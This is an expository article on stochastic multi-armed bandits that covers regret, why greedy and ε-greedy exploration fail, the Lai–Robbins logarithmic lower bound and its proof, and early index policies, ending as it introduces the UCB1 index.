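# UCB1 and logarithmic regret in stochastic bandits

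## The bandit problem and how regret is measured

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of several options and receives a random reward from it, without finding out what rewards the other options would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them must repeatedly decide which one to play. The problem was first studied for medical reasons. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that William Thompson came to it in 1933 through clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment works. The same problem now arises when websites choose headlines or advertisements.

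The learner must balance trying each option often enough to judge it (exploration) against using the option that looks best (exploitation). Each round spent on an inferior option loses some expected reward, and the regret is the total of these losses. UCB1, a policy published in 2002, plays the option with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, and its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

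### The stochastic setting

In each of $T$ rounds, a learner plays one of $K$ options, called arms; $T$ is the horizon. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, makes three assumptions in the basic model. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, and each play of that arm draws a reward independently from it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

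We use one small example throughout. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Arm 2 does the same with probability 0.8. The learner knows that there are two arms and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but not the two probabilities or which arm has the higher one. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) compares its policies on seven test problems, including this pair.

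### Regret as a count of plays

Write $\mu_a$ for the mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the highest mean, and $A_t$ for the arm that the learner plays in round $t$. The regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\mu^*-\mu_{A_t}\right],$$

where the expectation averages over the luck of the rewards and over any randomness in the policy.

A more useful form follows in two steps. Let $N_a(T)$ be the number of times the learner plays arm $a$ in $T$ rounds. Each play of arm $a$ loses $\mu^*-\mu_a$, so grouping the rounds by arm turns the total loss into $\sum_a (\mu^*-\mu_a)N_a(T)$. Taking the expectation then gives

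$$R_T = \sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)], \qquad \Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a.$$

$\Delta_a$ is the gap of arm $a$. The best arm has a gap of zero, so playing it adds no regret. In the example, arm 2 has a gap of 0.1, so a policy that plays it an expected 500 times has a regret of 50, regardless of when those plays occur. We can therefore bound regret by bounding the expected number of plays of each inferior arm. Auer and colleagues proved their 2002 theorem this way, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use the same approach in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

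The definition uses the mean reward of the chosen arm, not the reward the learner happened to receive. Over 10,000 rounds, arm 1's total reward averages 9,000 with a standard deviation of 30, and this variation has nothing to do with the quality of the choices. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call regret defined this way the pseudo-regret, and distinguish it from a stricter version that compares the learner with whichever arm gave the highest total reward in that particular run. A logarithmic guarantee is in general impossible for the stricter version, and the logarithmic results all concern pseudo-regret. For example, if both arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, no choice could be a mistake, yet after 10,000 rounds the luckier arm's total would be about 17 above its mean on average, and this excess grows with the square root of $T$.

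Regret compares the reward the learner records with the reward from playing the best single arm in every round. If two arms give a reward with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, a learner who always plays the second has zero regret but receives a reward in only about a fifth of rounds. A news site with low regret in clicks has collected nearly as many clicks as its best single headline would have brought. It may still do worse than a site that shows different headlines to different readers, and clicks may be a poor measure of what readers value.

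### Why pure exploitation fails

A pure exploitation policy, usually called the greedy policy, plays each arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest average so far. In the example, arm 1 returns 0 on its first play with probability 0.1, and arm 2 returns 1 on its first play with probability 0.8. Both happen with probability 0.08. Arm 1 then has an average of 0, and arm 2's average stays above 0 because it has already returned a 1, so the policy never plays arm 1 again. It loses 0.1 in expectation in every later round of such a run, which makes its regret at least about $0.08 \times 0.1 \times T = 0.008T$. The true regret is higher because the policy can also settle on the wrong arm in other ways.

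*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the greedy policy's failure to missing feedback. If the learner saw the rewards of both arms in every round, arm 1's average would soon recover from a bad start and the greedy policy would work well. Under bandit feedback, if the learner stops playing arm 1 after a bad start, that arm's average is never corrected.

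More initial plays do not eliminate this failure. With $L$ initial plays of each arm, arm 1 still returns only zeros with probability $0.1^L$, which is tiny for large $L$ but never zero. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) uses this kind of event to prove linear regret for every fixed number of warm-up plays. The failure does not require such extreme luck. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), work from 2023 showed that its probability remains substantial even after many initial samples, and failure with positive probability is typical when arms are unrelated. The outcome can differ when playing one arm gives information about the others, but even then, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that the greedy policy achieves sublinear regret only on problems easy enough for any reasonable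 algorithm to do so.

Linear regret can still be small over a short horizon. In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) split the regret of greedy policies into a temporary part from trying the arms and a linear part equal to $T$ times the gap times the probability of settling on the inferior arm. They reduce that probability by adding imaginary successes and plays to each arm's record, so that every arm starts out overrated and takes longer to abandon. As the adjustment grows, the probability falls exponentially, but the temporary part rises. In their simulations of 5,000 rounds, with two arms and with ten, regret appeared to level off, and their tuned versions matched or beat established policies. This is a real argument for using such policies when the experiment is known to end after a few thousand rounds, although for any fixed adjustment regret still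 grows linearly in $T$, with a very small slope.

### Why constant random exploration fails

The usual fix is to force some exploration. The ε-greedy policy plays the arm with the highest average with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ picks an arm uniformly at random. It cannot get stuck for good because it keeps playing every arm, but its regret also keeps growing for the same reason. With two arms, it plays arm 2 in at least a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the rounds in expectation, so the regret is at least $0.1 \times (\varepsilon/2) \times T$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is $0.005T$, or 5,000 over a million rounds, and most of it accumulates long after it is clear from the averages which arm is better.

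Using a smaller $\varepsilon$ for a longer horizon reduces regret. Suppose a learner spends $N$ rounds exploring. Exploration adds at most $N$ to the regret, and the remaining error in the averages, of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, can add regret of that order in each of the $T$ rounds. The sum $N + T/\sqrt{N}$ is smallest when $N$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, which makes the sum of order $T^{2/3}$ too. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for ε-greedy when $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the horizon as $T^{-1/3}$. Slivkins attributes the remaining inefficiency to the exploration schedule, which does not depend on the rewards and so gives a hopeless arm as many exploratory plays as a promising one. Auer and colleagues obtained logarithmic regret from a version in which $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the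 current round, but the user must supply a lower bound on the smallest gap in advance.

### Linear, square-root and logarithmic growth

Regret is sublinear if the average regret per round, $R_T/T$, tends to zero. Both $\sqrt{T}$ and $\ln T$ meet that standard, but $\sqrt{T}$ grows much faster. The linear column shows the lower bound on the greedy policy's regret in the example.

| Rounds $T$ | $0.008T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\ln T$ |
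|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

A hundredfold increase in the horizon multiplies the linear figure by 100 and the square root by 10, but adds only 4.6 to the logarithm. The table also shows that a growth rate alone does not rank two policies at a given horizon, because constants matter too. For example, $0.008T$ stays below $\sqrt{T}$ until round 15,625. Similarly, a policy with regret $10 \ln T$ does worse than one with regret $\sqrt{T}$ until about round 8,100.

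A policy often has both a logarithmic and a square-root regret bound. Chen and colleagues prove both for one upper-confidence-bound algorithm. Their gap-dependent bound applies to a single problem with fixed gaps and grows like $\ln T$ times the sum of $1/\Delta_a$ over the inferior arms. Their worst-case bound covers all problems and grows like $\sqrt{KT}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

The logarithmic and $\sqrt{T}$ rates are compatible because the hardest gap changes with the horizon. Take two arms with gap $\Delta$ and ignore logarithmic factors. Telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ plays of the worse arm, each adding $\Delta$ to the regret, for a total of about $1/\Delta$. A learner that never tells them apart has regret of at most $\Delta T$. The smaller of these two amounts is greatest when $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where both equal $\sqrt{T}$. At 10,000 rounds, the hardest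 gap is therefore about 0.01, with regret on the order of 100. In the running example, the gap stays at 0.1 however long the learner plays, so regret eventually grows logarithmically.

### Hoeffding's inequality, sub-Gaussian noise and KL divergence

Proofs about bandits need to know how far an arm's average can stray from its mean. For $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ and average $\hat\mu_n$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

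$$P(\hat\mu_n \ge \mu + x) \le e^{-2nx^2},$$

and the same bound holds for averages that are too low. After 100 plays of arm 2, the chance that its average has reached 0.9 is at most $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. After 500 plays it is at most $e^{-10}$, less than one in 20,000. Read the other way round, the inequality gives a margin of error: with probability at least $1-\delta$ the mean is no higher than the average plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. UCB1's exploration bonus is a margin of this form. Halving the margin takes four times as many plays, whereas a much smaller risk of error costs little, because $\delta$ enters only through its logarithm. To hold the risk at $1/T$, a learner needs a number of plays proportional to $\ln T$, and this is how the logarithm gets into the regret bounds.

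Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed number of plays, but in a bandit the number of plays $n$ is random and depends on earlier rewards. For example, a policy might play an arm a third time only if the first two plays gave zero reward. Slivkins handles this by imagining that each arm's rewards are written on a tape before the first round, and that the $j$-th play reveals the $j$-th entry. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the first $j$ entries for each fixed $j$. Summing the failure probabilities over all arms and all $j$ gives a bound that holds for whatever number of plays the policy makes.

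Rewards outside a bounded range need a substitute for the bound, and the common one is sub-Gaussian noise. A reward $X$ with mean $\mu$ is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ if, for every real number $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(X-\mu)}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The condition means that large deviations are no more common than in the tails of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A normal reward satisfies it with equality. By Hoeffding's lemma, any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies it with $\sigma = 1/2$, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi derive the inequality above from this lemma. For other values of $\sigma$ the exponent $-2nx^2$ becomes $-nx^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the plays needed for the same certainty. If a policy's bonus assumes too small a $\sigma$, its margins are too narrow.

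Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the rewards. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence takes account of their whole distribution and measures how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. For two arms that pay 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,(\ln p-\ln q) + (1-p)\bigl(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\bigr).$$

This is the average evidence, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, that one play of an arm with success probability $p$ provides against the hypothesis that its probability is $q$. For the running example, $\mathrm{kl}(0.8, 0.9)$ is about 0.044. The order of the arguments matters, since $\mathrm{kl}(0.9, 0.8)$ is about 0.037.

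Auer and colleagues note that the divergence is at least $2\Delta^2$, which is 0.02 for a gap of 0.1. Another of their test pairs, with success probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, has the same gap as the running example and a divergence of 0.0201, almost exactly the minimum. Each play of the weaker arm in this pair gives less than half as much evidence as in the 0.9/0.8 problem. The logarithmic lower bound on regret has this divergence in its denominator, so problems with the same gap can require very different amounts of exploration.

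## 1952 to 1995: why regret must grow at least logarithmically, and the first index policies

The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the bandit problem its modern form in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in November 1951. Until recently, statisticians had fixed the size and composition of a sample before collecting any data. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) considered experiments in which the choice of what to sample next can depend on all the results so far.

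Robbins's main example has two coins of unknown bias. A player makes $n$ tosses, choosing a coin each time, and earns a dollar for every head. Robbins stressed that the player never has to announce which coin is better. Only the money earned counts, which distinguishes the problem from an ordinary statistical test.

### Robbins's rules for two coins

Robbins began with a rule that keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. In the running example, with success probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the learner leaves arm 1 with probability 0.1 per round and arm 2 with probability 0.2. In the long run, it spends two-thirds of its rounds on arm 1 and loses about 0.033 per round. Picking an arm at random and keeping it loses 0.05 per round on average. Robbins calculated that, for any pair of coins, the switching rule loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run, compared with up to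 50 cents for a random choice. But its regret is linear because it ignores every toss before the last.

He then asked whether any rule could bring the average loss per toss down to zero for every pair of coins, and he found one. The player reserves two infinite sequences of rounds in advance, one for tossing coin A and one for coin B, which together make up a share of all rounds that tends to zero. In every other round, the player tosses the coin with the higher average so far. Both coins get infinitely many tosses, so by the law of large numbers their averages converge to the true means, and eventually the better coin has the higher average. The argument works for any two reward distributions with finite means. According to *Herbert Robbins* (Lai and Siegmund, 2018), the rule became the prototype for a class of methods that control engineers call "certainty equivalence control with forcing".

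A vanishing average loss is a weak requirement. Suppose the player tosses coin A in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and coin B in the round after each. In the running example, with arm 2 as coin B, this schedule forces 99 plays of arm 2 in the first 10,000 rounds and 999 in the first million. Those plays alone add about $0.1\sqrt{T}$ to the regret. A sparser schedule forces fewer plays of arm 2 but takes longer to correct an unlucky start by the better arm.

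Robbins also left open how small the average loss can be on the worst pair of coins for a given number of tosses $n$. It turned out to be of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018) re-derives the lower bound for $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1. For every policy and every horizon $T$, some problem makes the regret at least $\min(\sqrt{KT}, T)/20$. The hard problem in the proof has arms with success probabilities of 1/2 and slightly more than 1/2. This worst-case bound does not establish how small the regret can be on one fixed problem, such as two arms with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8.

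### The Lai–Robbins bound

*On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) describes the bandit research that followed, from 1960 to 1980, as mainly Bayesian. In this approach, the learner starts from a probability distribution over the unknown means and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under it. The best-known result is the Gittins index of 1979, which solves the problem exactly when the value of a reward shrinks by a constant factor each round. It is an index policy, which means that each arm gets a score computed from its own record and the learner plays the arm with the highest score.

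Robbins returned to his original question with Tze Leung Lai, a colleague at Columbia University. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, assumed that the learner knows the family to which the reward distributions belong, such as all coins or all normal distributions with a given variance. Each arm then has one unknown parameter. They considered policies whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$ on every problem in the family. Later authors call such policies consistent or uniformly fast convergent. (Lai and Robbins themselves used "consistent" for the weaker property of a vanishing average loss.)

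Write $\nu_a$ for the reward distribution of arm $a$ and $\nu^*$ for that of the best arm. Lai and Robbins proved that under any consistent policy, every suboptimal arm satisfies

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu^*)}.$$

Multiplying by the gaps and adding over the arms gives the bound on regret:

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu^*)}.$$

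In the running example, $\mathrm{kl}(0.8,0.9)$ is about 0.0444, so a consistent policy must play arm 2 at least about $22.5\ln T$ times in the long run, for a regret of at least about $2.25\ln T$. At a million rounds these formulas give 311 plays and a regret of 31. If arm 2 had a success probability of 0.85, the divergence would fall to 0.0122 and the minimum number of plays would rise to about $82\ln T$. Halving the gap multiplies the plays by 3.6 but the regret by only 1.8, because each mistaken play adds half as much regret. Arms with success probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 have the same gap as the running example, but the minimum for them is about $50\ln T$ plays of the worse arm.

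The bound is asymptotic and can be badly wrong at a small horizon. At $T=100$ the formula $22.5\ln T$ gives 104 plays of arm 2, more than the number of rounds. Garivier and colleagues show that regret starts out almost linear and becomes logarithmic only in a late phase.

The theorem would be false without the consistency condition. A policy that always plays arm 1 has zero regret in the running example, but if the two success probabilities were swapped, its regret would grow by 0.1 every round. For every problem, some policy always plays the best arm regardless of the rewards it sees, so no such bound can hold for all policies. Consistency excludes these policies by requiring low regret on the other problems in the class too, and the proof uses this requirement.

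### A short proof

Lai and Robbins compared the true problem with an altered one in which the inferior arm is best by a small margin. Garivier and colleagues keep that comparison but replace most of the original calculation with one inequality about KL divergence. Their argument is easiest to follow on the running example.

In the true problem, the arms have success probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. In the altered problem, arm 1 still has 0.9, but arm 2 has 0.91. A consistent policy must play mostly arm 1 in the true problem and mostly arm 2 in the altered one. It doesn't know at the start which problem it faces, and arm 1 behaves identically in both, so only rewards from arm 2 can distinguish them. The policy must therefore play arm 2 often enough to tell the problems apart, even when arm 2 is worse.

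**The inequality.** Let $\mathbb{E}$ denote expectations in the true problem and $\mathbb{E}'$ expectations in the altered one, and write $\nu'_a$ for the reward distribution of arm $a$ in the altered problem. Let $Z$ be any quantity between 0 and 1 that one can compute from the record of the first $T$ rounds. Garivier and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_a \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'_a) \ge \mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z],\mathbb{E}'[Z]\big).$$

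The left side measures how much evidence the full record contains for telling the two problems apart. Given the same past record, the policy chooses its next arm in the same way in both problems, so its choices add no evidence. Each play of arm $a$ adds $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'_a)$ on average. Summing over all rounds gives the KL divergence between the two distributions of the full record.

The right side measures the evidence that remains after reducing the record to a single yes-or-no answer. By the data-processing inequality, a summary of the data can never separate two hypotheses better than the data themselves. To turn the fraction $Z$ into a yes-or-no answer, Garivier and colleagues draw a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and answer yes if it is at most $Z$. The probability of a yes is then $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ in the true problem and $\mathbb{E}'[Z]$ in the altered one.

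**Choosing the summary.** Take $Z = N_2(T)/T$, the share of rounds that go to arm 2. Arm 1 has the same distribution in both problems and drops out of the sum, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[N_2(T)]\,\mathrm{kl}(0.8,0.91) \ge \mathrm{kl}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_2(T)]}{T},\,\frac{\mathbb{E}'[N_2(T)]}{T}\right).$$

Under a consistent policy, the first share on the right tends to 0 and the second tends to 1, so the divergence between them grows without bound.

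**Finding the logarithm.** For any $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) \ge (1-p)\ln\frac{1}{1-q} - \ln 2.$$

This follows from the definition by dropping the term $p\ln(1/q)$, which is never negative, and noting that $p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is never below $-\ln 2$. Here $1-q$ is the share of rounds that go to arm 1 in the altered problem. Substituting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N_2(T)]\,\mathrm{kl}(0.8,0.91) \ge \left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_2(T)]}{T}\right)\ln\frac{T}{\mathbb{E}'[N_1(T)]} - \ln 2.$$

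**Using consistency in both problems.** In the true problem arm 2 is inferior, so $\mathbb{E}[N_2(T)]/T$ tends to 0 and the bracket tends to 1. In the altered problem arm 1 is inferior. For any $\alpha>0$, however small, its expected number of plays there is eventually below $T^\alpha$, so the logarithm is at least $(1-\alpha)\ln T$. Dividing by $\ln T$, letting $T$ grow and then letting $\alpha$ shrink to 0 gives

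$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_2(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(0.8,0.91)} \approx 17.7.$$

The argument works if the altered arm's success probability is any value above 0.9, not just 0.91. With 0.901 the constant is 22.0, and it rises toward $1/\mathrm{kl}(0.8,0.9)$, or about 22.5, as this probability approaches 0.9. The same argument works for more than two arms, altering one inferior arm at a time.

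The logarithm thus arises because the policy may only rarely neglect arm 2 when arm 2 is best. To keep the plays of arm 1 in the altered problem below $T^\alpha$, the policy must neglect arm 2 there with probability at most about $T^{\alpha-1}$. Ruling out the altered problem with so small a chance of error takes a number of plays of arm 2 proportional to $\ln T$.

The same calculation gives a smaller lower bound when the consistency requirement is weaker. If a policy guarantees only that its regret on neighbouring problems is of order $\sqrt{T}$, then $\alpha$ must be at least 1/2, and the lower bound on plays of arm 2 halves to about $11.3\ln T$. For a policy that always plays arm 1, $\alpha$ equals 1 and the bound disappears. A policy can therefore beat the Lai–Robbins constant on one problem, but only by incurring much larger regret on others.

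The longer proof from 1985 shows that the lower bound holds in almost every run once $T$ is large, whereas the short proof shows only that it holds on average. Lai and Robbins considered the event that the policy plays arm 2 fewer than $(1-\varepsilon)\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$ times, for a small $\varepsilon>0$. Consistency makes this event very unlikely in the altered problem. So few plays provide too little evidence for the event to be likely in the true problem, so its probability tends to 0 there as well. The short proof, however, does not need the regularity conditions that Lai and Robbins placed on the family of distributions.

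### How the constant depends on the class of rewards

The 1985 theorem covers families with one unknown parameter per arm. Burnetas and Katehakis (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Sequential Allocation Problems*, extended it to families with several. With more freedom in the class, the altered problem can give arm $a$ any permitted distribution whose mean exceeds the best mean $\mu^*$. Each such distribution yields a lower bound on the plays, and the strongest bound comes from the one that is hardest to tell apart from the truth. For a class $\mathcal{D}$ of permitted distributions, Burnetas and Katehakis defined

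$$\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*,\mathcal{D}) = \inf\{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'):\ \nu'\in\mathcal{D},\ \text{mean of }\nu'>\mu^*\},$$

and this quantity replaces $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu^*)$ in the lower bound. Garivier and colleagues prove the result for any class of distributions with finite means.

The necessary amount of exploration therefore depends on which reward distributions the learner considers possible, as well as on the actual ones. Suppose arm 1 is still the 0.9 coin but arm 2 pays exactly 0.8 every time. If the class contains all distributions between 0 and 1, the learner must allow for an arm that pays 0.8 half the time and 1 otherwise, whose mean is 0.9. The divergence is $\ln 2$, because a run of $n$ payments of 0.8 has probability $2^{-n}$ under that alternative. A consistent policy must then play arm 2 at least about $1.44\ln T$ times, even though its rewards never vary. If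 the class contained only coins and constant payments, a single payment of 0.8 would identify arm 2's distribution, and the lower bound would be zero.

Enlarging the class does not always raise the bound. When arm 2 is the 0.8 coin, the bound is the same for the class of all coins as for the class of all distributions between 0 and 1, because in both classes the alternatives hardest to distinguish from arm 2 are coins with success probabilities just above 0.9.

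Normal rewards show the effect of one additional unknown. With a known variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence between an arm and the best arm is $\Delta_a^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the learner does not know the variance either, Cowan and Katehakis (2015), in *Normal Bandits of Unknown Means and Variances*, give the infimum as

$$\mathcal{K}_{\inf} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{\Delta_a^2}{\sigma_a^2}\right).$$

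This is smaller because the alternative may now have a larger variance as well as a higher mean, and the observed low rewards are less surprising under a wider distribution. The table gives the minimum number of plays per unit of $\ln T$.

| Gap divided by $\sigma$ | Variance known | Variance unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.87 |

Not knowing the variance hardly changes the number of plays needed when the gap is small. At a gap of three standard deviations, it almost quadruples that number, although few plays are needed either way.

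If no distribution in the class has a mean above $\mu^*$, the infimum is infinite by convention and the bound is trivial. Lai and Robbins excluded this case by requiring the family to contain distributions with means just above any given mean. The exclusion matters because regret can otherwise stay bounded forever, as in work cited by Garivier and colleagues on sub-Gaussian rewards where the learner knows the best mean in advance. The infimum can also be zero, and then no consistent policy has logarithmic regret. This happens in very broad classes, such as all bounded distributions with no known limit on their range, where a tiny chance of an enormous reward can raise an arm's mean above $\mu^*$ while hardly changing the rewards usually observed from it.

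### Policies that reach the bound

A policy that attains the lower bound must play each inferior arm about $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$ times, a number that depends on the unknown means. Robbins set his schedule of forced tosses in advance, so it could not adapt to those means. Lai and Robbins cite a rule by H. Reimnitz that adapted to the data and achieved logarithmic regret for two coins, but with a larger constant than the bound's.

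The 1985 policy of Lai and Robbins attains the constant. It starts by playing each arm once. In each later round, the leader is the arm with the highest average reward among those that have received at least a fixed small share of the plays. The arms take turns as challenger. The policy computes an upper confidence bound for the challenger, a value that its true mean is unlikely to exceed given its rewards so far. If this bound is at least as high as the leader's average, the policy plays the challenger. Otherwise, it plays the leader.

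For coins, Lai and Robbins reduced the comparison to a simple test. A challenger with a lower average than the leader gets a play in round $t$ if

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{\text{challenger}},\hat\mu_{\text{leader}}) \le \frac{\ln t}{n},$$

where $n$ is the challenger's number of plays and $\ln t/n$ is the simplest threshold that meets their conditions. Suppose that the averages in the running example are already close to 0.9 and 0.8. In round 1,000 arm 2 passes the test only if it has had at most 155 plays, and in round 10,000 only if it has had at most 207. These cutoffs are $22.5\ln t$, the same number of plays that the lower bound requires.

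Their proof needs two properties of the upper confidence bounds. For an inferior arm, the bound must drop below the best mean after about $\ln t/\mathrm{KL}$ plays. For the best arm, the chance that the bound falls below any fixed value under the true mean must shrink faster than $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is about $\ln T$, so these failures add regret that becomes negligible compared with $\ln T$ as $T$ grows.

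The 1985 policy was difficult to use in practice because each family of distributions needed its own confidence bounds, and some took a lot of computation. For coins, the policy needs only each arm's average reward and number of plays. For double exponential rewards, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of the centre, Lai and Robbins used medians and a sum of distances over an arm's entire record of rewards. That sum must be recomputed whenever the leader's median changes. Ren and Zhang also point out that the policy is not an index policy, because the arms take turns as the challenger and the challenger's upper bound is compared with the leader's average.

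Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, removed the turns and the leader. His policy scores every arm by an upper confidence bound and plays the highest. For an arm with estimated parameter $\hat\theta$ after $n$ plays, Ren and Zhang give the index as the smallest $\theta$ above $\hat\theta$ for which

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\theta,\theta) \ge \frac{g(T/n)}{n},$$

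where $g(x)$ behaves like $\ln x$ for large $x$. The index is the point at which the arm's own record becomes strong evidence against any higher value. Since $g$ depends on $T/n$, the standard of evidence relaxes for an arm that already has many plays. With $g(x)=\ln x$ and a horizon of 10,000, a coin that has averaged 0.8 over 100 plays gets an index of about 0.90. Using $\ln T$ in place of $\ln(T/n)$ would give 0.93 and more exploration.

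Lai proved that his rules are asymptotically optimal for exponential families, which include coins, Poisson counts and normal rewards with known variance. The rules attain the 1985 bound and approximate the best Bayesian policy, which connected the two lines of research. He also reported good results in simulations at moderate horizons. The index has two limitations. It contains $T$, so the user must fix the number of rounds in advance. Also, as *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Chan, 2020) notes, the bounds in both the 1985 and 1987 policies rely on KL information estimated within a specified parametric family.

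Two papers from 1995 addressed the need to know the horizon. Agrawal (1995), in *Sample mean based index policies by O(log n) regret*, constructed indices that use an arm's rewards only through their average. These indices are much simpler to compute, apply to many more distributions, and do not require a known horizon. Agrawal proved logarithmic regret with a constant based on KL divergence. For exponential families with one parameter, the average contains all the relevant information and the constant is optimal. For other distributions it generally is not, because the average discards other evidence in the rewards. In the earlier example of an arm that always gives a reward of 0.8, the lack of variation is strong evidence about the arm, but an index based only on the average cannot use it.

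Michael Katehakis and Robbins treated normal rewards with known variance in the same year. Cowan and Katehakis give their index as

$$\hat\mu_a + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of plays of arm $a$ so far. The formula follows from setting the normal divergence $(\theta-\hat\mu_a)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ equal to $\ln t/n_a$ and solving for $\theta$. It also shows directly why the policy attains the bound. Once the averages are accurate, an inferior arm stops competing when its exploration bonus has shrunk to the size of its gap. That happens after $2\sigma^2\ln t/\Delta_a^2$ plays, which is $\ln t$ divided by the KL divergence. With $\sigma=1$ the index is the formula that Auer and colleagues later named UCB1 and analysed for rewards between 0 and 1.

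Finding a provably optimal policy for normal rewards with unknown variance took another two decades. In 1996, Burnetas and Katehakis proposed replacing the bonus with $S_a\sqrt{t^{2/n_a}-1}$, where $S_a$ is the estimated standard deviation, but they could not prove that the policy was optimal. Their approach required the probability that the index falls below the true mean by any fixed margin to shrink faster than $1/t$. Cowan and Katehakis showed that it does not, because the estimated standard deviation can be far too small after only a few plays. With three plays, the probability is at least of order $t^{-2/3}$. They changed the exponent from $2/n_a$ to $2/(n_a-2)$, which widens the bonus for arms with few plays and makes almost no difference for arms with many, and proved that the modified policy attains the lower bound. They left open whether the original policy is also optimal.

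### What was missing in 1995

The optimality theorems of 1985 to 1995 concern the limit of $R_T/\ln T$, so they give no guarantee at any particular horizon. Suppose a policy plays arm 2 for the first million rounds of the running example and then switches to an optimal policy. The 100,000 it loses in those rounds is a fixed amount, so $R_T/\ln T$ still tends to about 2.25 and the policy counts as asymptotically optimal. The policies that researchers proposed were far more sensible, and Lai's simulations supported his. But someone planning a trial with 5,000 patients could not use the theorems to calculate an upper bound on the expected regret.

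Auer and colleagues provided explicit bounds of this kind in 2002. The older indices for normal rewards have since received them as well. For rewards with standard deviation at most $\sigma$ and a horizon fixed in advance, Ren and Zhang analysed the index with bonus $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln T'/n_a}$, where $T'$ is the number of rounds after one initial play of each arm. They proved that for $T'\ge 100$ the regret is at most

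$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{\sigma^2(2\ln T'+4)}{\Delta_a}+\Delta_a\right).$$

With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and $\sigma=0.4$, this comes to 36 at 10,000 rounds, compared with 29.5 from the Lai–Robbins formula. They also proved a finite-time bound with the optimal leading constant for a version of Lai's 1987 index.

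## 2002: the UCB1 policy and the proof of its logarithmic bound

In 2002, Auer and colleagues proved an explicit logarithmic bound on the regret of UCB1, a policy simple enough to run by hand. The bound holds after any number of rounds and for any distributions of rewards between 0 and 1, but its constant is larger than the one Lai and Robbins had shown to be attainable.

### How UCB1 chooses an arm

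UCB1 starts by playing each arm once. In every later round it gives arm $a$ the index

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

and plays the arm with the highest index. Here $t$ is the number of rounds played so far, $n_a$ is the number of those rounds that went to arm $a$, and $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward. Auer and colleagues adapted the formula from Agrawal's 1995 index. The policy stores only a count and a total for each arm, and it needs neither the horizon nor the gaps.

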